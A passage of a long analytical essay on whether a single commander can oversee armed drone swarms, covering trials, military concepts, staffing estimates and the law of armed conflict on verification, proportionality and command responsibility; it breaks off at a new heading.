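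ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says that the competition's rounds get harder and that companies that fail a round drop out. Evaluators test the software live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload. The department said on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced, in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The statement described the goals and praised the work, but the department plans to publish results only after the competition ends. It has therefore not yet published how many vehicles one operator has controlled with this software, or how many mistakes the operators made.

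Commanders are supposed to be able to give orders in plain language. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that two teams in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition included an OpenAI model in their bids. People familiar with the plans said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, control weapons or have authority over targets. *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* (Richman, 2026) reports that Google reached a later stage of the competition but withdrew after an internal audit.

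Even a language model used only to translate a commander's spoken order could send every drone that receives it to the wrong place if the model misidentifies the building the commander means. Showing the commander the model's interpretation on a map for confirmation before the drones act could reduce this risk, but each confirmation takes some of the time that speaking was meant to save.

### Fighter pilots with uncrewed aircraft

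The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct jet-powered drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The public record so far contains more tests of the drones than of pilots directing them. General Atomics reported that in October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct a single one of the company's MQ-20 drones while also flying the fighter.

A newer drone, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had flown alongside F-35 fighters by September 2026, but the company was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft as a team, according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026). In December, *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported the first live missile firing by another newer drone, the YFQ-42. Neither event shows how many such drones a pilot could direct.

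Pilots who must approve each attack can probably supervise only a few drones. If each drone takes 6.25% of a person's time, as in the earlier fan-out example, a pilot who can spare a fifth of their attention from flying could supervise three.

### Claims from Sweden, Israel and China

In a Swedish test in September 2026, a drone chose its own target and bombed it, but only within an area that a person had drawn on a map. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a single drone, so the test is not evidence that one person can control several drones. The person also decided less than in the Nemyx test in Florida, where the operator chose each target. How much control the person keeps by setting a boundary depends heavily on what else is inside it. A boundary around a village leaves far more of the decision to the software than one around an empty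 firing range.

The Israeli drone maker Aeronautics also says it has demonstrated that its own product lets one operator control several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

The largest recent military claim comes from Chinese state media, which say that a system called Atlas can control 96 drones. Nobody outside China has independently verified this. Even if the number is accurate, it measures only the system's capacity, and drones on preset routes could make an equally impressive video. Assessing an operator's work would require knowing whether the drones adapt during the flight, how many people are involved, and who approves each attack.

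### Delivery pilots with 100 drones

Civil delivery drones are the closest peacetime comparison, because companies need one pilot to supervise many of them to make a profit. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of supervision with pilots from Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company. The pilots used Wing's own interface to supervise simulated drones. Each pilot worked through two one-hour sessions, with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air in one and 80 to 100 in the other.

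The pilots' workload mostly stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between conditions. They understood the situation well throughout. The researchers concluded that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones mean worse performance.

That conclusion is too strong. The data for the busier condition came from six pilots. When six people are each compared with themselves, the average difference must exceed about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. The pilots also always did the busier session second, so practice could have hidden some of the extra difficulty. Still, the older theory has less support for aircraft than it may seem. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that much of the earlier research used ground robots, which must handle kerbs and other obstacles that drones can fly over.

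A more important difference from strikes is what the pilots had to decide. They watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and could pause the whole operation, but they did not check each delivery address. One decision to pause covers 100 drones as easily as 30, so it is not surprising that workload hardly changed. Pausing is also normally safe for a delivery company, whereas pausing a strike might expose the drones to enemy fire or leave troops without support.

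The delivery study therefore suggests that one person can oversee many reliable drones in flight, but it doesn't show how many attacks that person could examine.

### From the test range to combat

Public displays such as drone light shows can give a misleading picture of swarming. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* points out that these shows use preprogrammed routes and central control, and would not cope well with an enemy. OFFSET was much more demanding because the exercise disabled large numbers of robots and the operators had to respond to information they found during the mission. But it still differed from combat in several ways that made the operator's job easier.

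The Raytheon team's software already contained a three-dimensional model of the town's terrain, the outlines of buildings and some floor plans, and the team could rehearse its plans in simulation. Both operators had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. A soldier with a few weeks of training would probably do worse in a town that shelling had changed since it was last mapped.

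The targets were also unusually easy to recognise. Staff from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, which ran the exercises for DARPA, had put up 1,901 printed tags, and a robot that read one correctly could look up what it represented. Real vehicles and people have no such tags, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable way of recognising objects could increase the operator's workload. Live video might help the operator check the robots' identifications, but in earlier OFFSET exercises it was of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and the robots often lost contact, and inside buildings there was no connection.

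The network failed repeatedly, even though nobody was trying to jam it. The Raytheon robots communicated through a central base station and needed a clear line of sight to it. Northrop Grumman's team started with fixed Wi-Fi access points, but concrete buildings created large dead zones, and the team considered installing access points before a real mission impractical. It switched to a network in which robots pass messages to one another. Its original messaging software then stopped working well with more than a few tens of robots, so the team had to replace that too. Enemy jamming would make all of these problems worse.

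The 13 or 14 people who supported Northrop Grumman's single operator are only a rough guide to the crew that an armed swarm of the same size would need. Some of the people at Fort Campbell, such as the safety spotters and the person who revived disabled drones, were there only because of the exercise. An attack with drones that never return would also not need anyone to recover them or change their batteries during the mission. But it would need people to arm each drone, protect the launch site and supply replacements.

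## Proposals for a swarm mission commander

The trials so far have tested parts of a swarm commander's job. Descriptions of the whole job come mostly from concept papers, official plans and written scenarios, some about ten years old. These documents are good evidence of what armed forces want, but they can't show whether one person could do the job.

### Dividing the work among a few people

Scharre proposed in 2015 that a human commander should give the swarm a mission, such as searching an area or surrounding a building, without directing individual aircraft. In his interview with Army AL&T, he said that one person can direct only a single-digit number of vehicles individually, and compared this limit to that of an infantry fire team leader, who can manage three soldiers but not twenty. He said the size of a swarm that receives its task as one unit is "basically limitless".

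The higher figure holds only for orders that cover the whole group, not for approving individual targets. If the work is too much for one person, Scharre suggests two ways to share it. The swarm can split into smaller groups with a person in charge of each, or people can divide the tasks by function. In his example of a division by function, one person monitors the health of the vehicles, another sets goals, and another approves high-risk actions such as the use of force.

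Suppose that 100 aimpoints need approval within ten minutes and each check takes 20 seconds. If the team divides the work by function, its one approver needs 33 minutes, which delays the attack. If four people each command a quarter of the swarm, each spends a little over eight minutes on checks, which leaves less than two minutes to set goals and watch for faults. Someone also has to keep neighbouring groups from attacking the same target. A mixed team of six or seven would probably work better, with one person setting goals, one watching the vehicles and four or five approving attacks.

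The US Air Force's best-known proposal assigns two people to a swarm. In 2016 Colonel Brandon Baker, who ran the service's drone capabilities division, compared it to the novel *Ender's Game*, whose hero directs thousands of aircraft with a swipe of his hand. According to Defense News' *Air Force seeking out Ender's Game technology to enable drone swarms* (2016), Baker wanted a mission commander to direct the swarm while a second person supervised its network, aircraft and sensors and corrected problems. He thought better AI could probably remove some of this work. According to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force leader envisions smaller, swarming drones in combat*, he expected such a system in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

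Baker's cell has nobody whose main job is to approve attacks, probably because he had surveillance and jamming in mind. FlightGlobal reported that strikes might come later, and Baker expected a human to keep making the decision to fire. In an armed swarm, the mission commander would also have to approve attacks, or the cell would need a third person to do it. Northrop Grumman's crew at Fort Campbell included people in both of Baker's roles, but another 11 or 12 people supported them.

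The U.S. Air Force's plan for small drones, *SUAS Flight Plan 2016-2036*, also describes future operators who would each give tasks to many aircraft. They could select the level of autonomy and take control of individual drones. That would help if one drone malfunctioned or did something unintended, but the commander would then be piloting that drone while the rest of the swarm carried on. According to the plan, the Air Force had not yet programmed any purchases of new small drones.

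### Locust Swarm

Burdick, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes a swarm force in much more detail. In his concept, called Locust Swarm, teams of six people each launch 15 small aircraft from sites without runways and then hand them to remote controllers. Commanders can adjust how much the aircraft do by themselves. If they don't want full autonomy, they can use a hierarchy in which each local operator controls a group of aircraft and an operator-manager directs the local operators.

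Burdick illustrates the concept with a fictional crisis in Nigeria in 2019, in which the United States sends 100 swarms to help the government fight the militant group Boko Haram. The swarms watch important sites and alert a controller when they detect a possible threat. One swarm detects ten people by the fence of an oil refinery who seem to be carrying rifles and grenade launchers. American and Nigerian officials study the video and agree that the people are not police or soldiers. The Nigerian government uses a secure website to authorize force, and the American joint force commander orders the attack.

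Later, militants attack the police headquarters in the capital, Abuja. Five controllers hand their swarms to a single controller, who has them circle the building. At 15 aircraft per swarm, that would put 75 aircraft under one person. The joint force commander's order covers all the militants around the building, and the swarms bomb those farthest away first. The account mentions no bystanders, although the battle takes place in the middle of a city.

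Even this ambitious concept splits the job of running the attack among a controller who supervises the aircraft, another government that helps identify the people below, and a senior officer who gives the order.

The scenario also had no opposing team to look for weaknesses in the plan, as a war game could have had. Burdick wrote both sides, and he assumed that the militants would pose little threat to the aircraft. Some of his swarms have trouble with their internet links, but no enemy in the scenario tries to make the concept fail.

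### Recent plans

In 2024 Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, then head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described Reapers that would release small drones and hand the swarm to another unit on land or at sea. He wanted a human "on the loop, not in the loop". Defense One (2024) explains this as monitoring an assigned mission instead of steering, so he probably meant flying the drones, not approving attacks. After such a handover, the new commander would have to work within limits someone else had set, perhaps with little time to learn them.

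The Pentagon's Orchestrator competition is the most direct attempt to build the commander's tools. Jamison (2026), in *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*, reports that the software should turn spoken, written or touch commands into coordinated action while preserving human oversight. According to ExecutiveGov, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the organisations behind the competition, told vendors that commanders' orders should specify the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that later phases include finding targets and ultimately attacking them, so the limits would have to cover the use of force.

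A separate $1.1 billion American programme, Drone Dominance, is buying attack drones in four phases. Swarm Defense (2026), a company competing in it, says the later phases require each operator to control more than one drone. It also claims one person can control thousands of drones with its software, but it developed that software for drone light shows, where nobody has to choose a target.

Public accounts from other countries say less about the commander's job. In Britain, BAE Systems' *Stop operating drones, start commanding swarms* advertises progress towards air and ground swarms that one operator directs in ordinary language, but this is company marketing, not government policy. Ryan (2026) points out in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Ukraine and Russia have both created service-level drone organisations. A separate drone service can still give every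 drone its own pilot, however. Chinese state media's claims about the Atlas system also do not specify what its operator decides.

The United States plans a similar reorganisation. Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that it would include a new Autonomous Warfare Command and new career paths for operators of autonomous systems. The Pentagon wants the command in place by October 2027, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes it as still a concept, and some of its powers may need new laws. As of October 2026, Congress had not approved the nearly $55 billion the Pentagon wants to spend on autonomous warfare, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

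The project's leaders promised in an October letter not to declare new systems ready on paper. They want to choose which ones to keep based on performance in competitions, exercises and combat. This is a sensible standard, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

### Three commanders compared

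One person has directed many aircraft before, and the table compares the decisions each kind of commander makes. Its last column combines the proposals above, which differ in detail.

| Decision | Leader of an American bomber formation, 1943–45 | Mission commander of a strike package, 1991 | Mission commander of a swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and aimpoints | Air staffs and analysts choose | Planners choose | Planners choose, or software does within set limits |
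| Which aircraft attacks what | All bomb the same aimpoint | Planners decide, and the commander can adapt the plan | Software decides |
| Timing | Lead bombardier decides for everyone | Commander coordinates the groups | Software decides within a set period |
| Release of weapons | Each crew follows the leader | Each crew decides within its orders | Commander approves, or software acts unless stopped |
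| Response to losses | A deputy replaces a lost leader | Commander changes the plan | Software reassigns tasks |
| Calling off the attack | Leader, or a crew for its own bombs | Commander, headquarters or a crew | Commander if the link works, otherwise preset rules |

The lead bombardier looked at the target through a bombsight and decided when the bombs fell, but he did not choose the target. A swarm commander could have much more influence over which targets the drones attack, yet never see some of those targets.

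The strike package's commander had more to coordinate than anyone else in the air, but other people helped. Air Force doctrine of the time combined central control with decentralised execution. *Dynamic Command* describes the radar aircraft known as AWACS as extensions of the air operations centre, which made sure that crews met the objectives in the daily order. Swarm software would take over much of this supporting coordination as well as the commander's own.

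The bomber formation and the strike package also had people in every attacking aircraft who could notice a problem the commander had missed and hold their bombs. In an uncrewed swarm, the commander's team and the preset rules have to catch such problems.

### Decisions made before launch

If software makes more decisions in flight, people have to make more of them beforehand. They have to turn an order such as "keep trains off this line until morning" into limits for the software. None of the proposals fully assigns this work, so the last column of the table is an estimate based on how air forces already plan strikes.

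| Limit | Example | Who would probably set it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One stretch of track | Mission commander, within headquarters' plan |
| Time | Until 6 a.m. | Mission commander |
| Permitted targets | Military freight trains but not passenger trains | Headquarters and its lawyers, while programmers define how software recognises them |
| Limits on force | No attack near houses | Headquarters staff |
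| Loss of communication | Keep watching but do not attack | Mission commander, from options the programmers provide |
| Conditions for stopping | A passenger train approaches | Commander and staff, while testers check that the software detects it |

The area and the time are easy to state precisely, but the permitted targets are much harder. If a commander permits attacks on a "military freight train", a programmer has to decide which shapes, markings and movements count as one, and how certain the identification must be. Burdick calls the algorithms in such aircraft "premade decisions". In his scenario, people approve the attack at the refinery, but they get the chance to do so only because software has flagged ten figures by a fence.

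Several companies may write the software between the commander and the drones. The Los Angeles Times describes a bid for the Orchestrator competition in which Applied Intuition would provide the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would supply the software that controls the drones. An OpenAI model would translate the commander's words. If the interface and the control software define "near houses" differently, the drones could receive a different limit from the one the commander set.

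Testers are supposed to find such errors, but they can't try every combination of settings. If each of the six limits had only five possible settings, there would be 15,625 combinations, even without varying the weather, terrain or enemy behaviour. Commanders would therefore need to know which combinations the testers had tried, and staff might have to restrict commanders to those.

Preparation can also replace work that crews would otherwise do in the air. Lee (2014), in *Expanded Kill Chain Analysis of Manned-Unmanned Teaming for Future Strike Operations*, simulated a package of four crewed fighters and eight uncrewed aircraft. The first aircraft to reach the meeting point had to circle until the others arrived and linked up with them. Establishing the communications link before launch cut about two hours from the operation and removed the need for tankers. But the two launch platforms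 then had to be closer together, which put both at greater risk. In a simpler model of the attack itself, having a correct target solution affected success more than the weapon's chance of hitting or destroying the target did.

### Whether a swarm saves people

Baker called manpower efficiency a "must-have" for the Air Force. Burdick calculates that 400 people could launch 1,000 small aircraft, whereas a wing of 72 crewed combat aircraft needs 1,500 to 2,000 people. That is at least 73% fewer people, but the 400 includes only the launch teams.

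The table gives a rough estimate of the staff needed to keep 1,000 aircraft in use around the clock. It assumes that ten people share each seat, as with the Predator's pilots.

| Work | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery | 400 | Burdick's six people per 15 aircraft |
| Control | 670 | One seat per swarm of 15 |
| Communications and vehicle health | 115 | Two seats per 174 vehicles, like the two engineers at Fort Campbell |
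| Intelligence | 3,500 | One video feed per swarm, with 52 analysts as for a Predator patrol |
| Maintenance beyond minor repairs | Unknown | Burdick sends failed aircraft back to the United States |
| Legal advice | Unknown | The proposals give no figure |

Intelligence analysts make up most of the total. The U.S. Air Force warned in its plan that hundreds or thousands of small drones on surveillance missions would overwhelm its data-processing system, and it hoped that software on the aircraft would process more of the data. If software removed 90% of the analysts' work, their number would fall to 350. Without such software, the swarm would need more people than the crewed wing.

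Burdick's figure for the wing probably leaves out most of its analysts, so a fairer comparison excludes analysts from both totals. The swarm then needs 1,185 people for launch, control and communications, or 21% to 41% fewer than the wing. This comparison still slightly favors the swarm, because the wing's total presumably includes mechanics but the swarm's does not. The reduction also depends heavily on how many swarms each controller can run. If one controller could always manage five swarms, as in the battle for Abuja, control would take 134 people instead of 670, and the swarm would need 57% to 68% fewer people than the wing.

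The two forces would suit different targets, however. The Integrator, one of the small drones that Burdick discusses, can carry up to 37.5 pounds, so 1,000 of them could carry 37,500 pounds. The wing's 72 aircraft would carry 288,000 pounds if each had two 2,000-pound bombs. The swarm might attack 1,000 separate vehicles or radars, compared with 144 aimpoints for the wing, but its small bombs would do little damage to a large bridge. A swarm is therefore most likely to save people against many small targets, and may save none against a few strong ones.

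The number of legal staff needed is harder to estimate because their work depends on the targets, not the number of aircraft. A lawyer can review one rule about permitted targets faster than 100 individual targets. But a badly worded rule could lead to 100 unlawful attacks, so it deserves a much longer review than any one target. Someone also has to allocate radio frequencies, which the U.S. Air Force's plan treats as a job for specialists who coordinate with the drones' operators.

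The new career paths in the American plans leave the question open. They could give existing drone crews better training, or add a new group of specialists while the mechanics and analysts stay. But the plans suggest that the Pentagon expects autonomous weapons to need a substantial workforce of their own.

### Orders to software and orders to people

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) considers how this long-standing practice might apply to armed robots. *Designing for Doctrine*, a US Air Force university article, argues that steering each drone centrally conflicts with the service's doctrine because it rules out mission-type orders to the group. A swarm that works out its own tasks seems to fit the doctrine better.

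The comparison has some force because commanders already accept that they won't know exactly what their subordinates will do, and expect them to carry on when the radio fails. People also break the limits they are given. RAF bomber crews often released their bombs early under fire, while software has no fear of being shot down and would apply a limit the same way on every flight.

But a subordinate also understands what an order leaves out. To show how well simple guidance can work, Scharre cites the American paratroopers who landed in scattered groups in Normandy in 1944, and sums up their guidance as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". A paratrooper would have known not to shoot a French farmer or a surrendering German, although neither was dressed like him. Software that followed the order literally would attack both unless someone had programmed the exceptions.

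A subordinate can question an order too. A lieutenant who finds refugees on a bridge can call and ask whether the colonel still wants it destroyed. Burdick's swarms alert a controller before they attack, which gives people a similar chance to reconsider. But the alert contains only what programmers designed the software to detect. If the software could not recognise refugees, the controller might have to spot them on the video.

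These differences matter much less for some tasks than others. A swarm can spread out over an area or replace a crashed drone without understanding the commander's purpose, but deciding whether a particular truck is a proper target requires something much closer to understanding. Mission orders are therefore easier to defend for movement and the division of work than for choosing targets.

Automation could also move authority upwards, which is the reverse of mission command. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (2020) warns that new technology and faster fighting may concentrate decisions at the political or strategic level and bypass the advice of qualified staff. Burdick's scenario hints at this when the officer in charge of the whole operation personally orders an attack on ten people at a fence. President Johnson similarly approved strikes on individual bridges in Vietnam,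 but he had days to hear objections.

Software can't be punished for abusing the freedom a mission order gives it, as a human subordinate can, so any responsibility has to fall on the people who set its limits, approved its attacks, or built and tested it. Burdick considers it useful that Nigerian officials would authorise each attack, partly because this would give the United States "a degree of deniability" if civilians were harmed. Dividing approval between two governments would make it harder to hold either to account.

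## Legal analysis of who answers for a swarm's attacks

If software can't bear responsibility for a wrongful attack, a person or a state must. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already assigns duties to both. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the United States accepts that the basic principles behind the treaty's rules on protecting civilians bind everyone.

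### Duties before and during an attack

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires forces always to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are expectations, so the actual results of an attack do not determine whether it was proportionate.

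Article 57, on precautions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and not to launch the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

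These duties fall on people even if software does some of the checking. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also assigns them to people and does not require weapons to make legal judgments. A drone's identification of a truck is therefore evidence, like a radar reading, and the person who relies on it needs good reason to trust it. Automation bias matters legally as well as practically, because an operator who approves every suggestion has probably not done everything feasible to verify each one.

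Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon and must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is simpler for a bomb than for a swarm whose software may need changing every few weeks, as Ukrainian drone units have found. If an update changes how the drones recognise targets or divide them up, an earlier review may no longer cover the swarm, but fully reviewing each update could take longer than the update stays useful.

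### A commander's own order and other people's crimes

A commander can be criminally responsible for an attack in two ways, the first of which is by ordering it. An officer who knowingly sends a swarm against a crowded market is responsible just as if the weapon were artillery, and the swarm's control over its own route or timing is no defence.

Commanders can also be responsible for failing to control other people. Article 87 of the protocol requires them to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not do what they could to stop or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule for military commanders. It requires that the forces were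 under the commander's effective control, that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes, and that the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise proper control.

A drone is not a subordinate in this second sense. The rule requires a crime by someone else, and a machine cannot have the intent or knowledge that makes an attack a crime. A commander also cannot take the measures the rule demands, such as teaching a machine its legal obligations or handing it over for prosecution. The people who work with the swarm are subordinates, however, so Article 28 could apply if an operator added ambulances to the list of permitted targets and the mission commander ignored signs of it.

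The distinction affects how hard it is to convict a commander. A commander can be held responsible for failing to control subordinates if he or she should have known of their crimes. For most crimes that a commander orders, the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. A commander who carelessly trusted bad software might therefore escape both rules, because the order was not meant to harm civilians and no subordinate committed a crime.

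National law can still punish carelessness. American military law, for instance, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offense. National courts matter a great deal because the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court.

### One order and many aimpoints

If a commander gives a swarm a single order to destroy 100 enemy supply trucks in a district before morning, that could count as launching one attack or 100. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but gives no way to count them.

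Under Article 51, forces may not bombard several clearly separate military objectives as though they were one if the objectives are in a town or another area with a similar concentration of civilians. Twelve trucks parked in different streets are separate objectives, so the commander can't treat the whole neighbourhood as the target, but a fuel depot with twelve aimpoints is plausibly a single objective. Outside populated areas, commanders have more freedom to treat a group of targets together.

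How the attacks are counted also affects proportionality. Suppose ten trucks are on the list, nine of them on empty roads and the tenth beside a clinic, where an attack would probably kill eight civilians. Those deaths are weighed against ten trucks if the strikes count as one attack, but against one truck if each strike counts separately. Britain, Germany and several other countries declared when they ratified the protocol that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole. That reading makes sense if the trucks carry parts of one missile system, because destroying only nine would achieve little, but it makes less sense if each truck carries its own load of food.

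Even then, grouping the trucks would rarely justify the attack beside the clinic. A swarm can usually leave out one aimpoint with little loss of military advantage, and Article 57 requires feasible precautions of this kind. The duty to verify also applies to every objective, whether striking them counts as one attack or several. A commander may still be able to check several aimpoints at once. If reliable surveillance shows that only military vehicles are in a desert valley, that one finding covers every vehicle there, though it would not be enough in a town.

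### How long an assessment stays valid

How long an assessment remains valid depends on what could change, and no treaty sets a limit in hours. The people on a concrete bridge may be different within a minute, even though the bridge itself will still be a bridge tomorrow.

An invented example shows how quickly a large group of targets can go out of date. Suppose civilians arrive near each aimpoint at random, on average once every ten hours, and then stay. The chance that civilians have arrived near a given aimpoint within t hours of the check is 1 − exp(−t/10).

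| Time since the check | Chance of civilians at one aimpoint | Expected number of affected aimpoints out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 8 hours | 55% | 55 |

Ten minutes after the last check, a commander attacking one aimpoint can be fairly confident that no civilians have arrived, but a commander attacking 100 should expect civilians at one or two of them, without knowing which. An order that covers many aimpoints therefore needs more recent checks than an order for one to keep the total risk the same.

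The law doesn't require every weapon to be recallable. For example, nobody can call back an artillery shell. But if no one can intervene, the original assessment has to cover everything likely to happen before impact. That period is usually a minute or two for a shell, but it could be the whole night for a swarm ordered to operate until morning.

A reasonable test is whether the facts behind the approval could have changed without a person or reliable sensor detecting it. If so, the commander should renew the assessment or have the swarm hold back. The duty to cancel an attack applies only once a problem becomes apparent, so a commander could in theory avoid it by not looking. The duty to take feasible precautions should prevent most such avoidance, because keeping a camera on the target is often feasible. The preset rule for lost communications also matters legally, because an attack that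 continues after contact is lost relies entirely on the earlier assessment.

### Testing human control against area bombing

One common worry about autonomous weapons is that the user may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The bombing of the Second World War suggests that it is too strict to say human control requires knowing where each weapon will land.

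At the overall accuracy the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found, half the bombs aimed at precision targets fell outside a circle of about 0.9 square kilometres, so a bombardier could not know which building a bomb would hit. If control required that knowledge, almost no bomber crew of the time would have controlled its weapons, and many artillery crews today would not control theirs.

Area bombing also shows that human control is not enough to make an attack lawful. In the RAF's first thousand-bomber raid, on Cologne, people chose the city and the date, and a person in each aircraft released the bombs. But the target was a city full of civilians, and Article 51 would now forbid treating it as one military objective.

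A commander needs to know what the weapons might hit and how likely each hit is. Unguided bombs can land away from their aim point, while a swarm can mistake one object for another. Suppose a rocket launcher and a bus, each covering about 30 square metres, are close together in an otherwise empty field. At the survey's overall accuracy, one bomb aimed at the launcher has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of directly hitting the bus. A swarm that mistakes this kind of bus for a launcher 10% of the time puts it at far greater risk than a single bomb.

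But one bomb would almost certainly miss the launcher too. A 90% chance of a direct hit would take about 100,000 bombs, which would also have almost a 90% chance of hitting the bus. The swarm is much safer for the bus overall, even with its 10% error, but its errors are harder to predict from the map. A gunner can draw a circle around the aimpoint and see what lies inside, while a swarm's commander needs test results that show what the software confuses with a launcher.

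### Three composition rules and one mistaken strike

A commander's ability to predict errors also depends on how the drones combine what they detect. Burak Oktenli, a researcher on the governance of autonomous systems, argues in a Lieber Institute commentary that this also determines where responsibility can later be found. He describes three patterns. In one, a small group attacks only if every member's own threshold for a target is met. In another, a large operation succeeds if enough members reach their targets, whatever happens to the rest. In the third, a lead element coordinates and the others follow.

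The second pattern, "enough members succeed", doesn't quite fit with the other two. It is a way to judge the mission afterwards, while "every member agrees" and "followers obey a leader" are rules for deciding whether to attack. It also doesn't specify how each drone decides. Most simply, each could act on its own reading, but the drones could also vote.

A hypothetical mistake makes the differences clearer. A commander authorises a swarm to attack military fuel tankers on a stretch of road between 2 and 4 a.m. Five drones see a civilian milk tanker, and the swarm destroys it, killing the driver. Each drone mistakes a milk tanker for a military one 10% of the time and recognises a real military tanker 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the rules give these results.

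| Rule | Chance of attacking the milk tanker | Chance of attacking a military tanker |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |
| Each drone acts alone | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| The leader decides | 10% | 90% |

If the drones all run the same software and see the same side of the truck, their errors may not be independent. In the extreme case, all five are right or wrong together, so every row becomes 10% and 90%, and requiring agreement provides no protection.

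If every drone in the swarm must agree before an attack, Oktenli considers responsibility fairly easy to trace because the human confirmations are explicit and recorded. That is true only if a person confirmed each reading. If five programs each found that their threshold was met, the only human decisions were the commander's authorisation of attacks on fuel tankers and the choice of threshold by engineers and officers. The commander could reasonably have expected errors to be very rare if testers reported an error rate of 0.001%, but not if they had warned that the drones tend to make the same mistakes. A log could prove that all five drones agreed, but not that their readings were independent.

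If one drone attacks a milk tanker while others destroy six military tankers, headquarters counts the mission as a success because enough of the drones hit their intended targets. Nobody chose the milk tanker as a target, but a person had allowed the drones to attack without a second check. The commander could have foreseen roughly how many mistakes would occur, though not where. The six successes don't excuse the seventh attack, because the duty to verify applies to each objective. A log of the group's results would not show the error, so investigators would need that drone's sensor data and a record of why it chose its target.

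**Followers obey a leader.** The lead drone misidentifies the truck, and three others attack it without checking. The person who set the leader's parameters is easier to find, and could have foreseen that one wrong reading would send several weapons to the wrong place. Oktenli rightly asks whether that person understood what the followers would do. The log should show the leader's reading and the instruction it sent. This is simplest when the leader is fixed. Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Science Robotics* that in some robot swarms, temporary leaders emerge from the robots' interactions and nobody can explicitly control the ranking. A log would then have to record which drone was leading at each moment.

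Under all three rules, the commander probably committed no war crime, because the order was to attack military tankers. The commander may still have broken the duty to take precautions, even without having made the final choice. This could be the case if, for example, the commander knew that milk tankers used the road at that hour.

Oktenli says the rule and the place of the human decision are both fixed when the swarm is designed. That is too strong for a swarm whose commander can switch between methods of coordination, as Scharre proposed. If a commander can require either one drone or five to confirm a target, the commander should answer for that choice. Oktenli's practical advice holds whether or not the commander can switch methods. The Article 36 review should establish where human judgment enters in each mode, and the commander's legal adviser should understand the rule before the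 mission.

A swarm can be described as one agent made of many systems or as many agents with local goals. The Australian Army Research Centre considers this distinction important for planning, but it matters less for responsibility. Neither description would make the swarm a legal person or turn its drones into the commander's subordinates.

### How well Oktenli's examples fit

The three patterns are useful for analysis, but his examples from the war in Ukraine support them unevenly. For the first pattern, he cites work by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy on small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war, and says only that they operated close to this model. If each drone had its own pilot, the teams are an example of people coordinating, not of software that needs every drone to agree.

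For the second pattern, he cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies and is again cautious, claiming only that Ukraine is moving in this direction. The known cases fit the pattern only partly. Spider's Web could succeed without every drone reaching its target, but it reportedly had one pilot per drone. Swarmer's software divides the work of an attack, but its typical group has three drones and an operator who chooses the target.

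The third example is the weakest. Oktenli says analysts at the Royal United Services Institute have often described Russian long-range strike packages as a leader with followers. But Bronk and Watling, in their study for the institute, describe the basic Shahed-136 as flying to fixed coordinates, so a salvo of these drones has no leader. Other analysts there may have described more advanced drones, but the American bomber formations of 1943 are a clearer case of a leader with followers, since the crews released their bombs when the lead bombardier did.

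### What a log can prove

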